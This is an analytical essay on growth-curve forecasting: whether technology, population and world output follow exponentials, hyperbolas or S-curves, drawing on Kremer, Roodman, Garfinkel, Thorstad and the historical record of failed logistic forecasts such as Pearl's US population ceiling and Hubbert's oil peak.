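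Suppose β = 3, close to the estimate for the US economy, with λ = 1 and A starting at 1. Let one unit of research be the amount that raises A³ by 1. Doubling A raises A³ from 1 to 8, which takes 7 units. Doubling A again raises A³ from 8 to 64, which takes 56 units.

| Level of technology | Research since the previous doubling | Total research |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 56 | 63 |
| 8 | 448 | 511 |
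| 16 | 3,584 | 4,095 |

Each doubling takes eight times as much research as the last, but any level can be reached with a finite amount of research. Level 1,000, for example, takes about a billion units.

In practice, the lack of a ceiling may be little comfort. If technology starts out growing 1.5% a year and research effort never rises, the first doubling takes 156 years and the second takes 1,244. Most people living through the second doubling would probably say that progress had stopped. At a steady 1.5% a year, every doubling would take 46 years.

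Holding research effort constant slows progress much less when β is small. For chips, where β is about 0.2, the equation implies that transistor density would still have risen about a thousandfold between 1971 and 2014 if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level. The actual increase was about three-million-fold.

### Growing and shrinking effort

Suppose research effort R grows at rate n. The growth rate of technology A is δ·R^λ·A^(−β), which stays constant only if R^λ and A^β rise equally fast. R^λ grows at λn, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A. Technology therefore grows exponentially at rate λn/β.

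With λ = 1 and β = 3, research effort that grows 4.5% a year produces technology that grows 1.5% a year. This rate is stable. If technology grows faster than that for a while, ideas get harder to find faster than effort rises, which brings growth back down. If it grows more slowly, effort rises faster than the difficulty, and growth picks up.

If effort then stops growing, the growth rate of technology falls from 1.5% to under 0.5% within 50 years. The yearly gain also shrinks from the start, so a chart would look like an S-curve just past its inflection point, even though there is no ceiling. A bend in the curve is therefore weak evidence for a ceiling unless research effort kept growing during the bend.

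*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a more general version of the first result, in which A^β rises in proportion to cumulative research, after allowing for duplication. Under this equation, technology levels off only if the total amount of research ever done is finite. If research effort shrank by 2% a year forever, for example, all future research would add up to 50 years' worth at today's rate. With β = 3 and initial growth of 1.5% a year, that shrinking effort would keep technology from ever rising more than 48% above its present level.

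### What a logistic curve adds

Ord describes the diminishing returns in these models as scale-free. With β = 3, each doubling of the technology level takes eight times as much research as the one before, so no level is special. Diminishing returns of this kind can't by themselves stop technology from advancing.

The logistic curve does have a special level, its ceiling K. As A approaches K, the factor (1 − A/K) shrinks to zero, so the research needed for each further step grows without limit. This is the extra premise, and it is much stronger than the claim that each discovery takes more research than the last.

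Some sceptics of an intelligence explosion assume a ceiling without saying so. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, points out that an AI system could improve itself infinitely many times and still have limited intelligence. If the first improvement adds half of the starting level, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the system never exceeds twice its starting level.

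But suppose the improvements add a half, then a third, a quarter, a fifth and so on. These gains also shrink every time, yet the system passes twice its starting level after three rounds and ten times after 12,366, and it can grow without limit. Under the research equation with constant effort, gains eventually shrink even more slowly than this, whatever the value of β. Walsh supports his argument by saying that most AI systems have shown diminishing returns so far, but both series have diminishing returns and only the first has a ceiling.

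Walsh also cites the "complexity brake" of Paul Allen, Microsoft's co-founder, who suggested that the problems may get harder faster than AI improves. Even this would not necessarily produce a ceiling. Under Rescher's law, for example, the level still rises with the logarithm of cumulative research, which has no maximum.

### Running out of scientists and money

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, famously argued in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that the growth of science has a limit. The Scientist's *Science's Go-Go Growth* quotes his observation that science had grown tenfold every half century for more than 250 years, or doubled about every 15 years. Price thought this could not go on for another century. Today in Science History quotes his calculation that a further hundredfold increase would require "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population".

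He concluded that science was growing along a logistic curve. According to The New York Review of Books, he saw his contemporaries' worries about recruiting scientists and keeping up with the literature as signs that the curve was already starting to bend.

Price's arithmetic is correct, but it limits research effort (R in the equation), not the level of technology (A). If science reached a fixed share of a constant population, R would stay constant and technology would advance as in the table above. If the population kept growing, R could grow with it and technology could keep growing exponentially, but more slowly. Price's argument is a good reason to expect a slowdown, but it would imply a ceiling only if people also gave up on research or died out.

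It is unclear whether the slowdown came when Price expected. In his 1990s essay *The Big Crunch*, the physicist David Goodstein argued that the exponential expansion of science had ended about 25 years earlier. Yet by Bloom and colleagues' measure, American research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, doubling every 15 or 16 years on average, almost exactly Price's old rate. Their measure covers far more than academic science, so Goodstein could still be right about academic science itself.

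Price's limit on the number of scientists would also matter less if AI systems did the research, although the computers that run them would still cost money.

### Is logistic growth a general law?

Theodore Modis, a physicist who turned to forecasting, treats logistic growth as a general pattern in nature and society. On this view, an exponential is just the early part of an S-curve. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that Modis criticised Ray Kurzweil's data on accelerating technology as lacking scientific rigour. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad cites Modis for the warning that people who extend an accelerating trend tend to neglect the likelihood that it will flatten out.

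The logistic curve works well when growth uses up something countable. An epidemic slows because it runs out of people to infect, and total cases cannot exceed the number of people who were susceptible at the start.

It is harder to say what technological progress uses up. The obvious candidate is the stock of undiscovered ideas, but nobody knows its size, and discoveries often raise new questions. Modis can still argue that some ceiling exists because nothing physical grows forever in a finite world. This is a good argument, but it applies equally well to a ceiling at twice the present level or a billion times it, so it is of little use in forecasting the next few decades.

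Whether progress has a ceiling can depend on the measure. One of Ord's examples is the reliability of a machine. A machine that completes 90% of its tasks correctly fails once in every 10 tasks on average. At 99% it fails once in 100, and at 99.9% once in 1,000. The success rate can't exceed 100%, but the average number of tasks between failures has no maximum. Both measures describe the same machine, but at most one of them can follow a logistic curve.

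### Successive S-curves

A field may keep growing even if each technology in it follows an S-curve. Suppose a new technology reaches its limit every 20 years, and each limit is ten times the previous one. The field then grows tenfold every 20 years, or about 12% a year.

The airspeed record grew roughly in this way for most of the twentieth century. A French monoplane reached 204 km/h in 1913, a German propeller plane reached 755 km/h in 1939 and the American SR-71 jet reached 3,530 km/h in 1976. The record rose about 5% a year from 1913 to 1939 and about 4% a year from 1939 to 1976, although jets replaced propellers during the second period. Piston-engined propeller planes did level off, and by 1969 the fastest was only about 3% faster than the 1939 plane.

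Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the record of aircraft speeds as three or four generations of technology, each of which improved until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it. A forecaster in 1939 could have been right that propeller planes would soon stop getting faster and still been wrong about aircraft speeds overall.

Colliding beams gave particle accelerators a similar new start. In *Big and Small*, Ekers makes the same point about astronomy, where new technology has sometimes allowed growth to continue as it approached the limits of cost. New institutions can also help, as when research moves from individual scientists to national and then international facilities. Price himself noticed that growth often starts again after a quantity has levelled off, a pattern known as escalation.

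However, nothing guarantees that the next technology will arrive in time. For the field to keep growing exponentially, new technologies must keep multiplying the limit by about the same factor at roughly regular intervals. If each one adds only a fixed amount, growth is linear. If each takes twice as long to arrive as the last, growth is slower than exponential. Each may also cost more to develop than the last, in which case new technologies will keep arriving only as long as research budgets keep growing.

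A field can level off far below what is physically possible if nobody wants to pay for the next step. The SR-71's airspeed record has stood for 50 years, which Astral Codex Ten attributes to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop anything better. The X-15, a rocket plane, had already flown faster in 1967, at more than 7,200 km/h, but it doesn't count towards the record because a bomber carried it into the air.

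### How far away are the physical limits?

Physical limits are the most convincing reason to expect a ceiling, but they sit at very different levels. Ord distinguishes limits on intelligence from limits on what a given amount of matter and energy can do. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict every chaotic system. The limits of silicon chips, neural networks and available training data are lower, and new technology could remove some of them, as jet engines removed a limit on aircraft. AI might also stall before reaching any of these limits, for instance if a growing system becomes too complex to improve.

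Transistors on a flat chip are fairly close to the limit of how small they can get. Thorstad notes that the best circuits use transistors only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. Shrinking them to the width of one atom would raise their density a hundredfold, which is fewer than seven doublings, or about 13 years at the old pace of Moore's Law. Engineers will probably have to stop well before that, because small transistors are hard to cool and quantum effects disturb them. Chip factories also cost billions of dollars.

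The energy used per calculation is much further from its limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3×10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts, or 7×10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If each operation erases about 1,000 bits, the chip uses roughly 240,000 times the minimum energy. Closing that gap would take about 18 doublings of energy efficiency.

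The figure of 1,000 bits is only a rough guess, and silicon may never get close to Landauer's minimum. But the minimum applies only to erasing information. In principle, a computer whose steps are reversible could avoid much of this energy use, although nobody has built a practical one. Better algorithms could also get more out of each operation, and nobody knows how much further they can improve.

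Physics rules out endless exponential growth. A civilisation that spreads outwards at a limited speed reaches a volume that grows at most with the cube of time, and any exponential eventually outgrows that. But this limit would take an extremely long time to affect anything people are now trying to forecast. Ord notes that even if AI used all the energy of the Sun, it would be using only one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy.

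### Thorstad's case against a singularity

Thorstad uses both physical limits and rising research costs to argue against what he calls the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that the claim is so unusual that its defenders must provide strong evidence for it, and that four considerations make it less likely: ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks hold up progress, physical resources run short, and ability rises more slowly than computing power. He doesn't try to prove that the hypothesis is impossible.

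One might object that ideas get harder to find only for human researchers. Thorstad replies that the difficulty lies in the problems, just as a pond runs out of easy fish no matter who is fishing. He is right that replacing people with AI does not by itself lower β in the research equation, but it could greatly raise R.

His argument about bottlenecks implies a ceiling on the speed of research. If speedups can eliminate nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time but cannot reduce the rest, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. The same limit would apply to a research process with fixed steps. But research running ten times faster would still keep raising the level of technology. Researchers can also change the steps. In a discussion under Harris (2024), in *Summary*, one commenter points out that a developer short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use more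 computing power to produce it.

Thorstad's evidence on ability comes from a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. For chess and Go, this is partly because the Elo scale is logarithmic. Even linear growth has no ceiling. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of ability that rises exponentially, and they can now name METR's time horizon, which Tadepalli reports has doubled every four to seven months. An AI model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for software and research tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

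Thorstad is more convincing when he corrects the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose case for an intelligence explosion relied partly on the history of computer hardware. The design effort behind hardware's regular doublings rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, but Bostrom assumed it was roughly constant. On that assumption, doubling the effort should double the pace, so his comparison makes self-improvement look easier than it is.

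Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, objected in a comment on Harris's summary that economic models can produce hyperbolic growth even with strong diminishing returns. Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle, since stronger assumptions about growth can always outweigh them. So neither thinks rising research costs alone imply a ceiling.

*Rebooting the Singularity*, a 2025 reply to Thorstad by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, separates a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. This is a reasonable response, because an AI system could be dangerous long before it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The height of any ceiling also matters less, as long as it is somewhat above human ability.

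Researchers still disagree about how much evidence the hypothesis needs. Sevilla thinks accelerating growth is not an extraordinary claim, because it has been the norm for most of human history. Thorstad calls this "deeply misleading" and says the fastest sustained growth anyone has seen is exponential, meaning growth at a constant rate. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the historical estimates he knew of showed growth rates rising over time.

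## Has long-run growth followed a hyperbola?

World population followed a hyperbola fairly closely from about 1700 until the late twentieth century, when it fell below the curve. The data for earlier millennia are too poor to show whether the same curve fits them. Sevilla and Greenblatt rely on the longer record, including those millennia, when they call accelerating growth normal, so the quality of that record affects how surprising we should find an AI takeoff.

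### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* that projected an infinite human population on Friday, 13 November 2026. They collected 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years and fitted this formula, where t is the year:

N = 1.79×10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%, and the date had a margin of error of 5.5 years. The exact day was a joke; Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that it was von Foerster's birthday.

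The formula is the growth law dN/dt = k·N^p with p very close to 2, so the growth rate rises in proportion to the population. On such a curve, every doubling takes half the time left before the population becomes infinite. In 1960 the curve had 67 years left, so the population should have doubled in about 34 years, but it took about 39. The next doubling should have taken less than 17 years, and it still hasn't happened.

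| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.1 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 |

The last figure assumes that the population kept growing by about 70 million a year after 2023.

For more than thirty years, the population forecast looked too low. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to doomsday. But according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the growth rate had already peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968. By 1994 the formula required growth of 3% a year, about twice the actual rate. The population was still ahead only because it had grown faster than the formula in the 1960s and 1970s.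 The fit's failure was visible in the growth rate about twenty years before it was visible in the totals.

Yakovenko refitted the curve with data up to 2023. He plots 1/N against time, which turns a hyperbola with p = 2 into a straight line that reaches zero on the date when N becomes infinite. The data from 1700 to 2000 lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030, but after 2000 they bend away from it. His new curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 instead of going to infinity, but at recent growth rates the population had probably passed that level by the end of 2025. The curve fits the slowdown without explaining why people have fewer children, so there was little reason to trust its peak.

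### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for this kind of growth in 1993. For most of history, most people lived close to subsistence. When farming improved, the extra food supported more people instead of making each person richer. Those people also had ideas, which everyone can use at once, unlike a field or a plough. Twice as many people should therefore produce about twice as many useful ideas, which allow the population to grow faster still.

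If technology's growth rate is proportional to the population, and the population grows in step with technology, then p = 2. Kremer fitted his model to population estimates going back a million years. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) cites results from Kremer's paper that correspond to a p of 2.0 to 2.2.

This feedback loop can accelerate growth despite steep diminishing returns. Suppose output equals A·N^(2/3), where A is the level of technology, N is the population and the amount of land is fixed. Output per person is then A/N^(1/3). If it stays at subsistence, N must rise with A³, so doubling the technology level supports eight times as many people. If research effort rises in proportion to population, it also grows eightfold, which helps offset the greater difficulty of finding new ideas. With λ = 1, growth accelerates as long as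 β is below 3, meaning that ideas become less than eight times harder to find with each doubling of technology.

### Five separated regions

Kremer also tested his theory on regions that had lost contact with each other. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas separated Eurasia and Africa from the Americas, and cut off Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island. If all five regions began with similar technology, the larger ones should have had more people and therefore more ideas.

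By about 1500, levels of technology were in the predicted order. Eurasia and Africa were the most advanced, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out.

If size had nothing to do with technology, five regions would fall into this order only once in 120 times. But the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, and a larger landmass is likely to have more species worth domesticating. The test supports a link between size and progress, but it can't show that the number of inventors was the cause. It also compares regions only at the end of the separation, so it doesn't show that growth within each region followed a hyperbola. Roodman considered fitting his model to separate continents, but found the data for Africa and the Americas too sparse.

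### How falling fertility broke the loop

The loop works only if better technology leads to more people. In the second half of the twentieth century, it increasingly led to richer people with fewer children. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Roodman favours an explanation from the economist Oded Galor, in which modern technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

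If Galor is right, population growth slowed because technological progress itself changed how families used their extra income, not because food or land ran short. A forecaster in 1960 could have modeled the right feedback loop with good population data and still missed the slowdown, because nothing in the earlier curve pointed to it.

Research effort could still grow faster than the population as long as the share of people doing research kept rising, but that share can't rise forever. AI labour could restore the loop if economic output can buy more AI researchers, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts.

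### Roodman's model of world output

Economic growth accelerated too, and it has slowed less than population growth. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) plots how long the world economy took to double at different times in history. The doubling times fall roughly along a straight line that reaches zero early in the twenty-first century.

David Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, did the most careful statistical analysis of this pattern. His main data series starts in 10,000 BCE with a world output of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which he calculated by multiplying an estimated 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year. It reaches $73.6 trillion in 2019. His income estimates come mostly from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who has figures for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 but none in between. Roodman filled these gaps by assuming income rose and fell with population.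 As a result, incomes in his series fall slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death.

In simplified form, his model is:

growth rate of Y = s·Y^B + δ + random shocks

Y is world output, s and δ are constants, and B equals p − 1, so growth is hyperbolic if B is positive. The shocks represent events such as plagues and wars. They have lasting effects because a smaller economy grows more slowly. Roodman ran the fitted model 20 times from the same starting point. Output went to infinity before 3000 BCE in one run and had not done so by 5000 CE in others.

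His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so p is about 1.55. Starting from the 2019 economy, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. Including older data or using annual figures after 1950 moves the median to between 2041 and 2060. The model puts the probability that output never becomes infinite at about 10⁻⁶⁹, but this figure assumes that the equation holds forever, so it is almost no guide to the actual economy.

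Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to each date and predicting the next value. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile. The four values since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, high and low values would be scattered at random, but growth was faster than predicted during industrialisation and slower in recent decades.

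The projected date has also moved later. With data only up to 2000, Roodman's preferred method gives a median of 2031. Adding data through 2019 moves the median to 2047. A smooth hyperbola with B = 0.55 that goes to infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% in 2019 and 8.7% in 2026. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year.

### Hanson's growth modes

Roodman's errors would make sense if growth speeds up in steps. Robin Hanson proposed such a model in 2000. It treats world output over two million years as a sum of exponentials with different growth rates, which roughly represent hunting, farming and industry.

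A sum of exponentials can produce a fairly sudden acceleration. Suppose one part of an economy produces a million units and doubles every 1,000 years, while another produces a single unit and doubles every 20 years. For the first three centuries, the small part hardly affects the total. It overtakes the large part after about 400 years, and its share of output rises from 10% to 90% in about 130 years. The economy then doubles about every 20 years and stops accelerating, unless another part, still too small to notice, is growing even faster.

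In Hanson's estimates, farming societies grew more than a hundred times faster than hunting societies, and industry grew more than a hundred times faster than farming. He suggested that another such step could come within a century and make the economy double in days or weeks. But he was extrapolating from only two earlier transitions, which don't show that there will be a third.

Hanson's model and Roodman's differ much more about the present than about the distant future. In Hanson's model, the steady growth of recent decades is normal for an established mode, whereas in Roodman's it is a long run of lower-than-expected results. Roodman observes that Hanson's series of modes could also lead to infinite output at a finite date if each new mode arrived sooner and grew faster than the last.

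### Garfinkel's objections

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) argues that there is very little evidence of hyperbolic growth before the Industrial Revolution. He accepts that growth sped up over the surrounding centuries, but this may have been a single transition from slow to fast growth, with no long acceleration before it.

His strongest objection is that, as far as he could tell, all of Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. If a historian fills a gap in the data by assuming a smooth rise, a curve later fitted to those figures will partly reflect that assumption.

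Modest errors in the population estimates can remove the apparent acceleration. Kremer's series has about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. The population therefore doubled about every 1,850 years before the year 1 and every 1,130 years between then and 1500. If the population in the year 1 was really 255 million, one and a half times the usual estimate, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, and growth would have slowed down.

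Garfinkel also looked at archaeological datasets that economists had not used before. Most don't clearly show hyperbolic growth, and he considers the best-grounded ones weak evidence against it. He adds that Kremer's model probably overstates the role of innovation in early growth, and that it may not predict a hyperbola at all if one of its key parameters is based on more recent data.

Yakovenko's results give that view some support, although they rely on similar population reconstructions. He needs one curve before about 1700 and another after it. For a given population, the second rises about four times as fast. He attributes the switch to industrialisation and fossil fuels, though 1700 seems early for either to have had such a large effect worldwide. The earlier curve also accelerates, but so slowly that it would not reach infinity until the year 3130.

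### How strong are the replies?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment on Garfinkel's post, accepts that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration, but argues that discarding them mostly leaves the question open. Growth clearly sped up after 1500, where the data are best, and three exponentials with sharp breaks between them fit that period badly, so he considers a smooth model with fewer parameters a better starting assumption. He also suggests that smooth growth can look like a jump when one region grows faster than the rest, because that region barely affects the world total until it is large.

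Christiano is right that the data after 1500 don't look like a sudden switch, but a single transition spread over several centuries would also look like gradual acceleration while it was under way. It would differ from a hyperbola mainly at the end, when growth stopped speeding up. Roodman's low values since 1990 look more like that ending than like a hyperbola, though they could also be a temporary pause. Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in new bursts of innovation.

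Roodman replies that much of Garfinkel's post tests whether the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy (B = 1). Growth is still hyperbolic at B = 0.55, so evidence against B = 1 is not evidence against hyperbolic growth in general. He also thinks that comparisons between models need to account explicitly for random errors, since any curve "fits" if the errors can take any form.

But Roodman concedes that it is quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that all of these episodes are in the past. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* defends the idea of accelerating growth but calls the fit with past data "reasonable (though ambiguous)".

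On balance, Garfinkel's case against the ancient data is convincing, but it doesn't show that growth before 1500 was steady. How growth behaved then is still unknown, so the long-run record is weak evidence both for a general law of acceleration and for Thorstad's view that accelerating growth would be extraordinary.

### What a hyperbolic fit can show

A good hyperbolic fit is evidence that growth fed back on itself over the range of the data. The evidence is stronger if there is also a plausible mechanism, as there is for population. Economists can then check whether each step in the feedback loop still works, which is more informative than extrapolating the curve.

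Theory gives some reason to take such loops seriously. Roodman examined standard growth models in which the economy reinvests its output in every input, including people, machines and technology. Steady growth almost never occurs in these models unless the modeller assumes that some input grows at a fixed rate. It is therefore surprising that recent growth has been so steady. US output per person has grown about 1.7% a year since 1820, even though population growth, the usual explanation for steady progress, fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

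A fitted hyperbola becomes infinite at a finite date, so the equation must fail before then. The fit doesn't show which of the equation's assumptions will fail, when, or what will happen next. For population, the link between income and family size failed about fifty years before the projected date, and growth slowed gently. Ord notes that a hyperbola will probably stop fitting sooner than an exponential would, though not necessarily at a lower level.

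A boom can also end in collapse. In one of Roodman's simulations, the economy accelerates towards infinity. When he adds natural resources that renew slowly and that production uses up, output again accelerates for thousands of years, until the boom exhausts the resources and output falls to zero.

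## How well do fitted S-curves forecast?

Fitted S-curves forecast badly while growth is still speeding up, and they sometimes fail even after it has begun to slow. They do much better when forecasters know the ceiling from another source. A wrong S-curve is harder to spot than a wrong hyperbola, because it levels off at a number that looks reasonable.

### Two ceilings, one start

Suppose two quantities start at 1 and initially grow at 10% a year, but one levels off at 100 and the other at 1,000.

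| Year | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.70 | 2.72 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 7.08 | 7.36 | 1.04 |
| 30 | 17.3 | 19.8 | 1.14 |
| 40 | 36.5 | 52.0 | 1.43 |
| 60 | 81.2 | 289 | 3.56 |

Measurement errors of a few percent can hide the gap in year 20. In practice the curves are even harder to tell apart, because a forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate. If the second quantity starts out growing at 9.8% a year instead of 10%, the two stay within 1.4% of each other for the first 20 years, yet reach 81 and 265 in year 60. The difference becomes obvious too late to help someone who had to decide in year 20 how large a factory to build.

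*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to the ceiling's tiny effect on early growth. In year 20 of the example, the first quantity is growing 9.4% a year and the second 9.9%. A forecaster would have to infer a tenfold difference in ceilings from a difference of half a percentage point in growth rates. After the inflection point, new data help to estimate the ceiling but add little information about the initial growth rate.

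Some S-curves give no early warning that they will slow. Sandberg and colleagues describe one that grows exponentially until it reaches half of its ceiling and only then starts to slow, so even perfect measurements of the first half can't show where it will end. Early data can also mislead when the first people to adopt a product or catch a disease differ from everyone else. They simulated two epidemics in which 10% of the population differed from the rest in immunity and, in one of the epidemics, also in incubation time. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply.

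### How large are the errors?

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. For the quantity with a ceiling of 100, this means waiting until year 45 to learn that the ceiling is probably between about 80 and 120.

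The errors also tend to be underestimates. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warns that all fitting programs are biased towards a low ceiling. He compensates by fitting the same data several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, which he considers within the expected error.

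Sandberg and colleagues describe a related bias, in which fitted inflection points tend to fall close to the date of the forecast and fitted ceilings at about twice the current level. They suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth slows more at the start than later.

Knowing the growth rate in advance helps somewhat. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate and 1.04 when they knew it. The second result is less impressive than it looks because they began by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, and the average of that range is 1.

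Forecasters also have to choose what to fit. Modis fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue, and got very different forecasts. He preferred the cumulative fit and thought the company's niche could well be half full, which would put revenue near its peak. Microsoft's yearly revenue has since more than tripled, even after inflation. Modis had allowed for an exception if the company changed so much that it was in effect a different species. Its move into cloud computing might qualify, but nobody could have predicted that move from a curve fitted in 2007.

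### The population of the United States

Pearl and Reed (1920) made the best-known forecast of this kind in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*. They assumed that a population in a limited area grows in proportion to its size and to the room left, which gives a logistic curve. They fitted this curve to the censuses from 1790 to 1910 and got a ceiling of 197 million people.

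Population growth had slowed, from about 35% over the 1850s to 21% over the 1900s. But the fit shows the biases that Sandberg and colleagues describe. Its inflection point falls in 1914, four years after the last census in the data, and its ceiling is about twice the 1910 population of 92 million.

The forecast did well at first. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, found that it had missed by 1.6% in 1920, 0.3% in 1930 and 3.7% in 1940. They didn't know whether the low 1940 count was a passing fluctuation, but they refitted the curve to include it, which cut the ceiling to 184 million.

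| Year | 1920 curve (millions) | 1940 curve (millions) | Census (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | – | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | – | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | – | 131.4 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
| 1980 | 174.9 | 166.3 | 226.5 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |
| Ceiling | 197.3 | 184.0 | – |

The census figures from 1950 include Alaska and Hawaii, which add less than 1%.

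Refitting made the forecast worse, because the new data came from the Great Depression and the baby boom followed soon after. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (2003) shows that the population had passed the higher of the two forecast ceilings by mid-1967. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* attributes the faster growth to the United States being an open system, which people can enter from outside.

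The 1940 fit should have been fairly reliable under Debecker and Modis's rule, because the data covered about 70% of the fitted curve and census errors are well below 10%. The rule implies at least 90% confidence that the true ceiling was below 221 million, but the population passed that level before 1980. The rule accounts for errors in measuring a logistic process but not for changes in the process itself.

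A simpler check, whether percentage growth was still falling, would have exposed the failure sooner. Percentage growth on a logistic curve falls continuously from the start, as the statistician Udny Yule noted in 1925 (quoted in Shulman 1997, *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*). In the United States, it rose from about 7% in the 1930s to 18% in the 1950s. By 1960 the US population had clearly departed from both curves, although it was still below both ceilings.

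Pearl and colleagues had always said that the curve would hold only without a "serious or cataclysmic alteration" in the conditions of growth. A baby boom is hardly cataclysmic, though. The condition is reasonable, but it makes the forecast much less useful, because nobody can tell in advance whether it will be met.

Later fits have produced very different ceilings. Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data* gives a ceiling of 443 million for a logistic curve fitted to the censuses through 2000. Pearl's world curve was no more accurate than his American one. According to Time's *Flattened Population*, he expected world population, then about 2.1 billion, to level off at 2.6 billion. It is now about 8.3 billion.

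### Oil and solar power

The geologist M. King Hubbert made a similar forecast for oil in 1956. Yearly production is the slope of the curve of total oil extracted. If that curve is an S-curve, production peaks at the inflection point, when half of the oil is gone, and then declines. Sandberg and colleagues recount that Hubbert predicted US production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000.

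US production did peak in 1970, at about 9.6 million barrels a day, and fell to about 5 million by 2008. For almost forty years this looked like a success for S-curve forecasting. Then companies learned to extract oil cheaply from shale. Production passed its 1970 level in 2018 and has since exceeded 13 million barrels a day.

Oil in the ground is finite, as Hubbert said, but the ceiling on his curve was the amount that companies would find worth extracting, which depends on technology and prices. World production did not peak when he expected. Sandberg and colleagues collected many later predictions of an imminent world peak, not all based on S-curves, and found that they had fairly consistently failed.

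People can make this mistake without fitting a curve. Astral Codex Ten describes how the International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* kept forecasting that annual solar installations would level off, while they kept growing. In 2009 the agency expected global solar capacity to reach 244 gigawatts by 2030, but it passed that level in 2016.

Total capacity reaches the inflection point of its S-curve when yearly installations stop growing, so the agency in effect kept putting that point in the present, as fitting programs tend to do. However, its projections come from a model of energy markets and policies, so their failure is only indirect evidence against fitted S-curves. Astral Codex Ten attributes the same error to United Nations projections that falling birth rates will soon flatten out, and to an S-curve that researchers fitted to AI time horizons in early 2026.

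### When the ceiling is known

Market shares are easier to forecast because they can't exceed 100%. Fisher and Pry used this fact in their 1971 model of how a new product gradually displaces an old one. In the model, the ratio f/(1 − f) grows exponentially, where f is the new product's share. This makes f a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, so a forecaster only has to estimate the speed and timing of the change.

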